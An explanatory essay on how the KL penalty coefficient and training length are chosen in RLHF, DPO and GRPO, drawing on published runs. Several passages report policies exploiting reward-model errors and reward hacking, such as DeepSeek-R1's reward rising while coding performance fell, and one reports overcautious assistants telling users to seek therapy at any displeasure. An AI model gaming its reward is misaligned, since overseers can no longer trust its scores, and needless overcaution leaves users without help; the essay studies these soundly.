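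A reader who knows only β therefore cannot tell what policy a run produced. The number of updates, the learning rate and the algorithm also affect the result, and knowing the final KL divergence as well is still not enough to identify the policy. Hubinger and colleagues do not believe the convergence result holds for early stopping or for PPO's own limits on each update, though they suspect the difference may not matter much in practice. Defenders of Korbak and colleagues describe such limits as implicit KL penalties. The limits restrict how far the policy moves, but the example shows they can lead to a different policy.

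Training for longer does not guarantee convergence to π* either. Dymetman tested this with sequences of three tokens from a three-token vocabulary, with a reward of 1 when the first and last tokens matched. Nine of the 27 possible sequences were correct, and the reference model produced a correct one about 35% of the time. The policy's only input for each token was the one before it, so it had no direct access to the first token when generating the last.

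The trained policy gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat one token throughout when β was 0.2, and to just one of them when β was 0.1. The reference model conditioned on success would have given the six other correct sequences a combined probability of about 49%. A policy with this limited memory could not have matched that distribution exactly, but it could have come much closer.

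Dymetman then let the policy see both earlier tokens, so it could represent the target. Exact gradient steps from the reference model still led to a collapse when β was small, because the early steps pulled the policy towards a few correct sequences. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, even though the objective and the small β were the same. This toy problem is far simpler than language, but it also removes sampling noise and estimation errors, which usually make convergence harder.

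### Is the reference model a good prior?

If two responses have the same reward, π* keeps them in the same ratio as the reference model at every β. Any flaw that doesn't affect the reward therefore survives, even if training converges to π*. Korbak and colleagues list offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty among the faults that language models pick up from their training data. A reward for clarity alone would not change how common false answers are relative to equally clear true ones.

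The prior can also keep good responses rare. Suppose the reference model gives a familiar wrong answer half the time and an unusual correct one once in a million responses. For π* to give them equal probability, the correct answer's reward must be higher by β log 500,000, or about 13β, which is 1.3 when β is 0.1 and 13 when β is 1. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does π*, whatever the response's finite reward.

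The conditioning hypothesis requires more of the prior, which Hubinger and colleagues take to be a pretrained model that predicts text about the world. In most RLHF runs, however, the reference model has already been trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate chosen demonstrations. The formula applies to either model, but conditioning the fine-tuned one produces a modified imitator of those demonstrations, which may no longer predict the wider world.

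### Does the reward scale mean anything?

The standard preference formula gives reward scores a scale, on which a difference of 1 means odds of e to 1 (about 2.7 to 1) that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response. At β = 1, π* multiplies the reference model's odds of producing that response rather than the other by the same factor. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e^10, or about 22,000.

The labels record which response people preferred, not how often a model should produce each one, so they don't justify such a large change. Exponentiating the reward to get a target distribution is a modelling choice, and β sets how strongly it turns a mild preference into a near certainty.

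A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure is easier to interpret, but the effect of a given β still depends on the reference model. Dymetman calculates the β at which π* succeeds 90% of the time. It is 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, 0.45 if it succeeds half the time, and infinite if it already succeeds 90% of the time, because no change is needed. The same β therefore sets different target success rates for a weak model and a strong one. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate directly and calculating β from it, which requires an estimate of the reference model's success rate.

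For a less clear-cut property, such as politeness, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how probable it is that a response has the property, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. With β at 1, π* then multiplies the reference model's probability for the response by people's estimate, as Bayes' rule requires. Where this is impossible, they recommend at least bounding the reward, which limits the size of the update. The limit depends on β, since rewards that span a range R can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(R/β).

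### Is the reward accurate near the reference model?

Keeping the policy near the reference model helps only if the reward model is accurate there, and it is only partly accurate. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) tested reward models on held-out comparisons. Those trained on human labels chose the response that people preferred 72% to 79% of the time, depending on the task, while those trained on AI labels did so 68% to 74% of the time.

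To see the effect of a scoring error in the three-response example, suppose C's score of 3 is a mistake and C is really worth 0, the same as A. Only B then has any true value, and a policy's average true reward is the probability that it gives B.

| β | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 2.74 | 0.08 |

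At β = 2, training improves the policy despite the error, because it moves some probability from A to B. At β = 0.5, the policy nearly always gives C, the overrated response, and is much worse than the reference model, though its average score has risen almost sevenfold. The penalty helps here because C is rare and its error is moderate. It protects much less when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but still common enough to matter.

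### When an AI judge scores responses directly

In ordinary RLAIF, the reward model is trained on early responses and goes out of date as the policy moves away from them. Lee and colleagues avoided this with direct-RLAIF, which has no separate reward model. During training, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10. The reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability the language model assigns to each rating and rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

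The objective still assumes that the judge's ratings are accurate, although this judge was not trained on a fixed set of the policy's early responses that the policy could drift away from. The judge may still overrate unfamiliar text, and if it does, training would reward the policy for producing it. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the judge's ratings stayed accurate as the KL divergence grew.

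Human evaluators compared summarization policies trained with direct-RLAIF and ordinary RLAIF, both using feedback from the same small PaLM 2 model. They preferred direct-RLAIF to the supervised model 74% of the time, and ordinary RLAIF to the supervised model 68% of the time. When they compared the two with each other, they chose direct-RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length.

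Lee and colleagues suggest that the direct version benefits from avoiding both an outdated reward model and the errors of training one. Another possibility is that the judge is better at rating one response than at comparing two. When they swapped the order of two summaries, the small model favoured the same position 56% of the time. They averaged its choices over both orders to reduce this bias, but a judge that so often favours a position still provides little signal to learn from. A judge that sees only one response cannot have this bias. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

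The direct version's test on helpful dialogue used the same checkpoint as judge and starting policy, and evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. Using one model in both roles also means the prior and the evidence may share mistakes. If a model tends to state a particular falsehood and also rates it highly, the update makes the falsehood more common.

Like a reward model's score, a rating on the ten-point scale has no natural relation to probability. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.05 and weighted the reward by 1 − β, equivalent to a β of 0.053 in the objective used here. If the direct runs also used that setting, each extra point from the judge would multiply a response's odds under π* by about 68. Moving from the lowest rating to the highest would multiply them by about 3 × 10¹⁶, so the bounded scale would place almost no practical limit on the update.

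## How the KL coefficient is chosen

Developers must set β before training starts, because the penalised objective does not determine its value. They try several values and evaluate the resulting models, let a controller adjust β during the run, derive it from the KL divergence they want, or copy a value that someone else used. Papers often report the value without explaining how it was chosen.

### Sweeping values and judging the models

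Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with different values of the KL coefficient β and had labelers rate the responses on a seven-point scale. Ratings were poor when β was 0 and when it was 2. The best values were around 0.01 and 0.02, and their main models used 0.02.

The best-policy formula suggests why a β of 2 was too high. If one response scores a point more than another, training to the optimum multiplies its odds against the other by only 1.6, so even a fully trained policy stays near its starting point. At 0.02, the factor is e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, and a policy that reached the optimum would almost always give the top-scoring response to each prompt. This setting still produced some of the best-rated models, presumably because the runs ended long before reaching that optimum. The sweep therefore found a good β for runs of that length, with that learning rate and that reward model.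 Much longer runs might need a higher one.

RLHF had made Ouyang and colleagues' models worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP. In another sweep, they tested whether a stronger penalty would prevent this. They used a 1.3-billion-parameter model, measured divergence from the original pretrained model, which still had the lost ability, and raised β as far as 2.0. The losses on the two tests remained, and the reward on validation prompts fell sharply.

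Mixing some next-token training on the pretraining data into each update did work. A large enough weight on this extra term restored the benchmark scores of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and human ratings hardly changed with the exact weight. The KL penalty may have failed because it averages the log ratio over responses to the training prompts, which came from customers. A policy can get worse at a reading test without that average changing much. If so, no value of β would solve the problem.

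The β that developers choose also depends on how they judge the runs. Developers who pick the run with the highest reward will tend to pick a weak penalty, whatever people think of the responses. Weaker penalties also gave higher accuracy in the mathematics experiments by Shah and colleagues, but the test measured almost the same thing as the reward and gave little sign of any harm a weak penalty might do elsewhere.

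Sweeps also take a lot of compute. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that reinforcement learning on a 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. Trying five values at that size would take 1,600 GPU-days before anyone rated the summaries, and repeating each value with several random seeds would multiply that figure. Developers can sweep on a small model and use the result for a large one, but this assumes that the reward keeps the same scale. That assumption was easier for Ouyang and colleagues (2022) to make because they used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of every size.

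### Adjusting β to hit a target

The seed-to-seed differences in final KL divergence that Ziegler and colleagues saw at a fixed β made it hard to tell whether one model was better than another or had simply moved further. Their remedy was a controller, a rule that raises β when the policy has moved too far and lowers it when the policy has not moved far enough:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

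new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the current KL divergence is 9. The error is 3/6, or 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2. The controller therefore multiplies β by 1.02. If the divergence stayed at 9, β would take about 35 adjustments to double. At 6.6 nats the error would be 0.1 and β would rise by 1%, and at exactly 6 β would not change.

Ziegler and colleagues' released code adjusts β once per batch. Their batches contain 1,024 episodes, so 35 adjustments take about 36,000 episodes, less than 2% of a two-million-episode run. The limit on the error keeps one unusual batch from disturbing training, since even a KL estimate of 30 nats would raise β by only 2%.

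The same limit can cause trouble early in training. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its KL divergence is zero and the controller lowers β by 2% per batch. After 100 such batches, β would be at 13% of its starting value. By the time the policy reached the target, the penalty might be too weak to hold it there, and the divergence would overshoot until β recovered. The starting value of β therefore still matters, though less than when β is fixed.

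A controller also turns the KL limit into a target. When a policy can gain little reward by moving away from the reference model, it stays close under a fixed β, but a controller keeps lowering β until the policy moves anyway. This is useful in an experiment that compares models at equal divergence, but less useful to a developer if the extra movement brings no benefit.

The KL target is now the number that has to be chosen arbitrarily. Ziegler and colleagues set it to 10 nats when they trained for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. They showed that a larger divergence allows a higher reward but makes the text less natural, and this trade-off does not determine which target is best.

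A KL target also doesn't carry over easily to other tasks. The continuations in those style tasks were 24 tokens long, so a target of 6 nats allowed an average of 0.25 nats per token. At the same rate, a 1,000-token answer would need a target of 250 nats. Older versions of the open-source library TRL nevertheless used this kind of controller by default, with a target of 6 nats regardless of response length.

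### Choosing β for a desired KL divergence

A developer who can predict where a run will end can choose β to suit and then leave it alone. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, did this so that they could compare two rewards fairly. One was the ordinary reward model score, r. The other was a transformed version:

u = log( 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r₀)) )

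r₀ is the score of a response that is already good enough. For harmlessness, it was the score of a reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses to the prompt. Well below r₀, the transformed reward rises almost point for point with r, and above r₀ it soon levels off.

Suppose people would prefer response A to the good-enough response 99% of the time, and response B to it 99.9% of the time. With β at 1 and the ordinary score, the best policy multiplies the odds of B over A by about 10. With the transformed score, it multiplies them by about 1.01, since both responses are already good.

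Because the transformed reward levels off, it pushes the policy away from the reference model less strongly, and a run with the same β ends closer to that model. Comparing the two rewards at equal β would therefore mix the effect of changing the reward with the effect of moving less. Wang and colleagues used a heuristic to predict the KL divergence at which each run would converge, and chose different values of β for the two rewards so that the divergences would roughly match. The transformed reward needed a smaller β to reach the same divergence.

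With the two policies matched this way, the one trained on the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. It also beat the starting model more often than the ordinary version did at every level of KL divergence, according to both a PaLM 2 judge and a reward model much larger than the one used in training. Because the policies were matched, the difference is unlikely to have come from one moving further from the starting model.

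If scores under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best-policy formula gives a KL divergence of s² / (2β²) for the best policy. Halving β should quadruple the divergence. A developer who wanted a divergence of 10 nats with a reward whose standard deviation is 1 would set β to 1/√20, or about 0.22.

Three runs by Stiennon and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula, because they used the same starting policy and reward model but different values of β. In the last column below, the first run's value is given, and the other two are calculated from it with the formula.

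| β | Final KL divergence (nats) | Prediction from the first run (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 15.2 |

The divergence rose somewhat faster than the formula predicts. Each value was run only once, so variation between seeds could explain some of the gap. Real scores also may not be normally distributed, and the runs may not have converged. The formula must fail when β is very small, because the best policy's KL divergence cannot exceed that of a policy that always gives the top-scoring response.

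Even so, the table shows that a small change in β can have a large effect. With β at 0.07 instead of 0.10, the policy ended two and a half times as far from the reference model. The reward model and the size of the models also matter. At a β of 0.05, a run with a later reward model ended at 18 nats, and one with a larger policy and a larger reward model ended at 14.

### Copying a value

Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for both of their main runs and give no reason where they state it. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduces their work, kept 0.05. Lee and colleagues also used 0.05 when they trained on the same collection of Reddit posts, and they too give no reason where they state it. Their policies were PaLM 2 models instead of GPT-3-style ones, some of their labels came from an AI system, and they trained with a version of REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient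 algorithm than PPO. The match with earlier work suggests that they inherited the value, though they may have tested it and found that it worked.

Copying β makes sense in a reproduction, which is meant to repeat the original conditions, but it is riskier when the reward model changes. If a new reward model's scores are spread twice as widely, the same β gives half the penalty relative to the reward, and the configuration file won't show the difference.

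Values also spread through software, since anyone who doesn't change a library's default adopts it. In 2025 releases, the default was 0.05 in TRL's PPO trainer, 0.01 in OpenRLHF, and 0.001 in verl for runs that put the penalty in the loss. TRL's GRPO trainer first used 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, and later changed its default to zero, which removes the penalty. Because defaults change between versions, readers can't tell what β was if a paper says only that it used a library's default settings.

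### Published values

The table below gives coefficients from well-known runs, including runs from three works not yet discussed. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's chat models, *Tülu 3* (2024) describes an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length.

| Source | Algorithm | β | Reward scale | Form of the penalty | Reason for the value |
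|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news | PPO | 0.1 | Mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model | Log ratio, summed in the reward | None beside the value |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit | PPO | 0.03 | Same | Same | None beside the value |
| Stiennon and colleagues | PPO | 0.05 | Human-written summaries average 0 | Log ratio, summed in the reward | None beside the value |
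| Ouyang and colleagues | PPO | 0.02 | Human demonstrations average 0 | Log ratio, summed in the reward | Within the best range in a human-rated sweep |
| *Llama 2* | PPO | 0.01 for the two smaller sizes, 0.005 for the two larger | Standardised scores | Penalty in the reward | None beside the value |
| Lee and colleagues | REINFORCE | 0.05, equivalent to 0.053 | Reward model's score, multiplied by 1 − β | KL term in the objective | None beside the value |
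| DeepSeekMath | GRPO | 0.04 | Standardised within each group of responses | k3 in the loss | None beside the value |
| *Tülu 3* | PPO | 0.05 at 8 billion parameters, 0.07 at 70 billion | 10 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | Penalty in the reward | Sweep |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | GRPO | 0.001 | Standardised within each group of responses | k3 in the loss | None beside the value |

These values cannot be reliably ranked from strict to lenient. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues normalised the average reward but not its spread, so 0.05 is not necessarily a stronger penalty than 0.02. The entry for Lee and colleagues has the same problem, and they also weight the reward by 1 − β. Wang and colleagues describe their coefficients with the same kind of weighting.

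The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. *Tülu 3* uses a β of 0.05 with a reward of 10 for a correct answer, so using the same β with a reward of 1 would make the penalty ten times as strong relative to the reward.

The summarization runs of Ziegler and colleagues and the chat runs in *Llama 2* both standardise the reward, but response length also affects how their coefficients compare. A log ratio summed over a whole response tends to grow with its length, and a chat answer can be much longer than a summary. If a policy diverges by the same amount at every token, a β of 0.03 on a 75-token summary gives the same total penalty as a β of 0.0075 on a 300-token answer. The second value is within the range that *Llama 2* used, so the two penalties could be about equally strong even though the coefficients differ by a factor of three to six.

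The GRPO values can't be compared directly with the PPO ones, because the two algorithms usually apply the penalty in different places and rescale the reward differently. *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1* allow the fairest comparison because they use the same algorithm, estimator and type of reward scaling. The fortyfold drop from 0.04 to 0.001 probably reflects a much weaker penalty, but part of the difference may have another cause, since the later run also replaced its reference model during training.

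Recent papers still rarely give reasons for their choice of KL coefficient. *Right in the Right Way* is an exception. It uses a small β out of concern for stability, and knowing this helps a reader judge when the value might be worth copying.

Developers of the most widely used closed models usually don't publish the KL coefficient. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld details of the training method, citing competition and safety. System cards for later closed models describe many safety tests but generally omit the KL coefficient, the reference model and the final KL divergence. The published details therefore come mostly from older research models and open-weight models, and may not represent current practice at the largest developers.

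### β in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model and without sampling responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It also has a coefficient, β, from the same penalised objective.

The method turns the best-policy formula around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

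r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The standard preference formula then needs only the probabilities from the two models:

P(labeler prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−βm)

Here m is the log ratio for y₁ minus the log ratio for y₂. DPO changes the policy so that these predicted preferences fit the labels.

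In the bread question, the formula gives the labeler's 73% chance of preferring the fuller answer when βm equals 1, so m must be 1/β. The resulting policy is also the best policy in reinforcement learning with the same β.

The match requires labels that record how often people disagree. Many datasets have only one label for each pair, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one to cover more comparisons. If the only label for the bread question favours the fuller answer, the best prediction is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as m grows. No positive β then sets a finite stopping point for that pair, although training on other pairs may still limit how far the policy moves.

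In this situation, β mainly determines how soon a pair stops having much influence. The predicted preference reaches 90% when m is 4.4 nats if β is 0.5, and when m is 22 nats if β is 0.1. With a lower β, training keeps pushing the two responses apart for longer, and how far apart they get partly depends on the length of training. DPO also never measures the KL divergence of the policy's own responses, so a developer cannot assume that a β of 0.1 will move a model equally far in DPO and PPO.

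Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 for most of their experiments and to 0.5 for summarization. A single value is the same for every preference pair, whether the preference is clear or doubtful. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair during training.

For each pair, ε-DPO estimates how the policy would behave if β were slightly lower or slightly higher. The best policy's log ratios are proportional to 1/β, so the method can approximate a policy trained with a different β, without training one, by scaling the gap between the current policy and the reference model. If a lower β would separate the preferred response from the rejected one more clearly, and a higher β less clearly, the method lowers β for that pair. If the reverse is true, it raises β, and otherwise it leaves β unchanged.

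The method replaces a fixed coefficient with a rule that responds to the data, much as the controller of Ziegler and colleagues does for a whole run. The developer still has to choose a starting β and the size of each adjustment, ε. The rule also relies on correct labels. If a labeler marked the wrong response as better, separating the two responses more clearly makes the policy worse.

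## How the number of training steps is chosen

The number of training steps determines how close the model gets to the endpoint that the coefficient β would produce if training went on long enough. Developers usually fix the number of steps in advance, save checkpoints during the run, and keep one of them.

In some runs, the KL penalty is so weak that the outcome depends mostly on when training stops. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, used a β of 0.001, and its policies typically stayed within 100 nats of the starting model, so the penalty rarely took more than 0.1 off the reward. By the standard preference formula, a difference of 0.1 means that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

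### A step is not a fixed amount of training

Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million episodes. For the style tasks, they collected the episodes in batches of 1,024 and made four passes over each batch, with one update per pass. Each run therefore had about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates. For summarization, they used batches of 512, so each run had about 3,900 batches and 15,600 updates.

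A run with fewer steps can even train on more responses than a run with more steps, because batch sizes differ between papers. Wang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps with a batch size of 32, which comes to 640,000 responses. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained for only 200 steps, but each step used 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, for a total of about 1.6 million responses, two and a half times as many.

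Counting episodes doesn't solve the problem, because episodes differ in length. The style continuations of Ziegler and colleagues were 24 tokens long, so two million of them contain 48 million tokens. Cheng and colleagues allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens, and fewer than 3,000 responses of that length would contain 48 million tokens. Researchers therefore often measure large runs in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run.

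### How far the policy moves in one step

The learning rate scales each change to the weights. With Adam, the usual optimiser, a weight rarely moves much more than the learning rate in one update, so the learning rate times the number of updates is a rough upper limit on how far any weight can move.

*Llama 2* used a learning rate of 0.000001, split each batch of 512 responses into eight parts and made one update on each part. Its longest runs had 400 batches, or 3,200 updates. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a limit of 0.0032 on how far each weight could move. The style runs of Ziegler and colleagues had a learning rate of 0.0000141 and 7,800 updates, so their limit was 0.11. That is more than 30 times as high, although they made only about two and a half times as many updates. The models are too different for these limits to predict KL divergence.

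Developers can't freely raise the learning rate to shorten a run. When Ouyang and colleagues trained their smaller models without pretraining text mixed in, every run with a learning rate above about 0.000008 diverged.

Learning rates also change during a run. Wang and colleagues raised theirs gradually over the first 2,000 steps, so those steps moved the policy less than later ones. In some runs, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* halved the learning rate every 100,000 samples. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, the same rough limit implies that even an endless run could move the weights no further than 200,000 samples at the original rate. The PPO runs in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) leave the policy unchanged for the first 30 steps while they train the value model, which estimates expected reward.

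A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how to change the model's weights, but it leaves fewer updates for the same number of episodes. A developer with 256,000 episodes can split them into 4,000 batches of 64 or 250 batches of 1,024. Ouyang and colleagues tried five batch sizes in this range on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, and 512 did best in human evaluations.

Training on the same batch several times adds updates without new responses. The extra updates usually change the model less than you would expect from their number, because PPO's clipping removes the gradient for tokens whose probabilities have already changed enough. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used one, two or four passes in different experiments, and more passes typically made training more stable.

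### Fixed budgets

The simplest method is to fix the number of steps before the run starts, often to limit compute. One iteration of PPO on the 70-billion-parameter version of *Llama 2* took about 330 seconds, so 400 iterations would take about 37 hours. Comparing ten settings at that length would take more than two weeks on the same hardware.

A step budget fixed in advance can end a run while the policy is still improving or let it continue after the policy has started to get worse. Ouyang and colleagues normally trained for 256,000 episodes and found no benefit from training their 1.3-billion-parameter model for longer. In three runs of 512,000 episodes, its scores on the reading tests DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

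They left open whether larger models or more prompts would change this. Their runs used about 31,000 different prompts, so after 256,000 episodes the model had already answered each prompt about eight times.

### A plateau in the reward

Other developers train until the reward levels off. Wang and colleagues chose 20,000 steps because every run in their sweep had converged by then. They needed convergence because they could not match the KL divergences of two policies while the divergences were still changing.

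The score can plateau because the policy is close to the best one for that β or because the learning rate has fallen so low that the policy hardly changes, and the plateau alone doesn't show which. Stopping at a plateau is also too late to prevent overoptimization, which happens while the score is still rising.

### A limit on KL divergence

A developer can instead stop training when the KL divergence reaches a chosen value. Runs with different random seeds then end at about the same divergence, without a controller that adjusts β. The rule also does not depend on how the developer counts steps.

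The KL limit is as arbitrary as a controller's KL target, and a sensible value for either depends on response length. KL divergence also doesn't measure how much reward the policy gained, since two policies with the same divergence can earn different rewards.

The "early stopping" setting in older versions of the TRL library can be confusing because it ends only the passes over a single batch, when the policy has moved too far from the version that sampled that batch. The run then continues with the next batch, so the setting doesn't limit the total divergence.

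### A second reward model

The rules so far don't test whether the reward model still scores the policy's responses accurately. A second reward model can partly test this, as long as the policy hasn't trained on its scores.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes such a test. The researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained separate preference models (their term for reward models) on each half. They trained policies against a model from the first half and regularly scored them with models from the second. The policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the researchers scored each one with second-half models of all seven sizes.

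The policy was scored by two preference models, only one of which was used to train it. Their scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the model used in training gave the higher average score. The most likely explanation is that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

The gap shows that the training score had begun to overstate the improvement by 150,000 samples, but the policy could still have been improving more slowly, so developers don't necessarily need to stop there. A fall in the second model's score would be a stronger reason to stop. The 150,000 figure also may not apply to other runs, because these limited responses to 32 tokens and made two passes over each batch.

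The researchers did not consider the test conclusive, because both models may fail in the same way. If labelers tend to favour long answers, for example, both halves of the data contain that preference. A policy that pads its answers would then score well with both models, and their scores would not diverge. The test also leaves each model with only half of the comparisons to learn from.

Other developers have used a second model that differs more from the first. *Llama 2* used a more general one, trained on varied open-source preference data, and its scores did not diverge from human preferences. The developers suggest this may be because they kept updating their models, which went through five rounds of RLHF. Wang and colleagues evaluated their policies with a much larger model than the one used in training, but trained both on the same preference dataset. A larger model can correct some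 of a smaller one's mistakes, but both can learn the same mistakes from the labels.

Even a good judge may not identify a single best stopping point when the reward covers several goals. At an earlier stage of the Anthropic project that ran the split-data test, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Stopping sooner would have reduced the excess training for harmlessness, but it would also have left the policies with even less training for helpfulness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

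### Benchmark scores on saved checkpoints

Many developers let a run continue and choose among its checkpoints afterwards. They do not have to judge during the run when to stop, but they still have to decide how to compare the checkpoints.

*Probing Preference Representations* evaluated a checkpoint every 200 steps and kept the one with the highest reward on validation prompts to deal with overoptimization. This can give only limited protection. Validation prompts show whether the policy has become too specialised to its training prompts. But if the same reward model scores both sets of prompts, they do not show whether the policy is exploiting that model's errors, because a checkpoint that exploits them more successfully gets a higher score.

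Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem. *Tülu 3* evaluated checkpoints on development benchmarks and kept the one that did best. However, abilities that the benchmarks don't measure can get worse unnoticed. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. A developer who chose checkpoints by mathematics scores would not see these changes.

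When the best of many checkpoints is chosen by its score, that score also tends to overstate how good the checkpoint is. Each score is partly luck, and the highest one probably benefited from more luck than most. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new questions gives a less biased estimate.

### Human inspection

Of these checks, human judgment is the closest to what RLHF is meant to improve. Ouyang and colleagues used the checkpoints that labelers rated highest as their final models.

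In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers compared checkpoints from different stages of training, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, the rating scale used in chess. The models improved significantly during training, but by much less than the preference model predicted.

Errors in the preference model explain only part of the gap between its predictions and the crowdworkers' judgments. Another significant part arose because the preference model scored one response at the end of an existing conversation, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. A reward curve can therefore overstate the benefit of more training partly because it measures a different task.

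Human evaluation is too slow and expensive to run on every checkpoint. *Llama 2* therefore chose among models by their reward scores first and used human evaluation only for major versions. Even its large human evaluation, with about 4,000 prompts and three raters for each, included no coding or reasoning prompts, and raters judged only the last response in a conversation.

Small differences are also hard to detect. With 4,000 independent comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 1.5 percentage points, and two neighbouring checkpoints could easily differ by less than that. Raters may also miss a well-written falsehood, and more comparisons don't correct a mistake that most raters make.

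### Published run lengths

The table converts several published lengths into responses. *DeepSeek-R1* covers two models, and the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned only from verifiable rewards.

| Run | Reward | Length as published | Total responses | Reason for the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Reward model | 2 million episodes | 2 million | None beside the value |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Reward model | 256,000 episodes | 256,000 | No benefit from longer runs at 1.3 billion parameters |
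| *Llama 2* | Reward models | 200 to 400 iterations of 512 | 102,400 to 204,800 | Early stopping based on held-out prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward model | 20,000 steps, batch size 32 | 640,000 | Enough for convergence in every run |
| *Tülu 3* | Verifiable | 100,000 episodes | 100,000 | Best checkpoint on development benchmarks |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifiable | 10,400 steps of 512 | 5.3 million | None beside the value |
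| DeepSeek-R1, final stage | Verifiable, with preference rewards in the last 400 steps | 1,700 steps | About 870,000, if each step still used 512 | Longer training on preference rewards risked reward hacking |
| Cheng and colleagues | Verifiable | 200 steps of 8,192 | 1.6 million | None beside the value |

The two longest runs by number of steps are those of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and of Wang and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had about half as many steps but more than eight times as many responses. Each of its steps is one update. Each round of sampling produced 8,192 responses, which were split into 16 parts with one update per part, so its 10,400 steps correspond to 650 rounds of sampling.

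The final stage of DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest published case of developers choosing a run length because of the quality of the reward. The *Nature* version of the paper says they added general instructions and preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training longer with those rewards could lead to reward hacking. The supplement shows the reward rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems falls. At 512 responses per step, 400 steps would be about 205,000 responses, the same as the longest runs in *Llama 2*.

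The runs in the table differ in model size, response length and available compute as well as in reward type, so the table can't show whether verifiable rewards let developers train for longer than learned ones do. It is plausible that they do, because a correct answer remains correct however far the policy moves. But Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million episodes with a reward model, while *Tülu 3* used only 100,000 with verifiable rewards.

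### Predicting the return on a longer run

As runs became more expensive, researchers began to look for ways to predict whether a longer run would be worth the cost. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on their own study, and fitted this curve to the early part of a run:

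pass rate after C GPU-hours = R₀ + (a − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

The pass rate is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. R₀ is its value at the start, and a is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has risen halfway from R₀ to a, and b controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours and b is 1. The curve then predicts:

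| GPU-hours | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 46.7% |
| 20,000 | 52.0% |
| 40,000 | 55.6% |
| 80,000 | 57.6% |

Doubling compute from 5,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds nearly 7 points, while doubling it from 40,000 to 80,000 adds about 2. A developer can stop when the next doubling no longer seems worth the extra GPU-hours.

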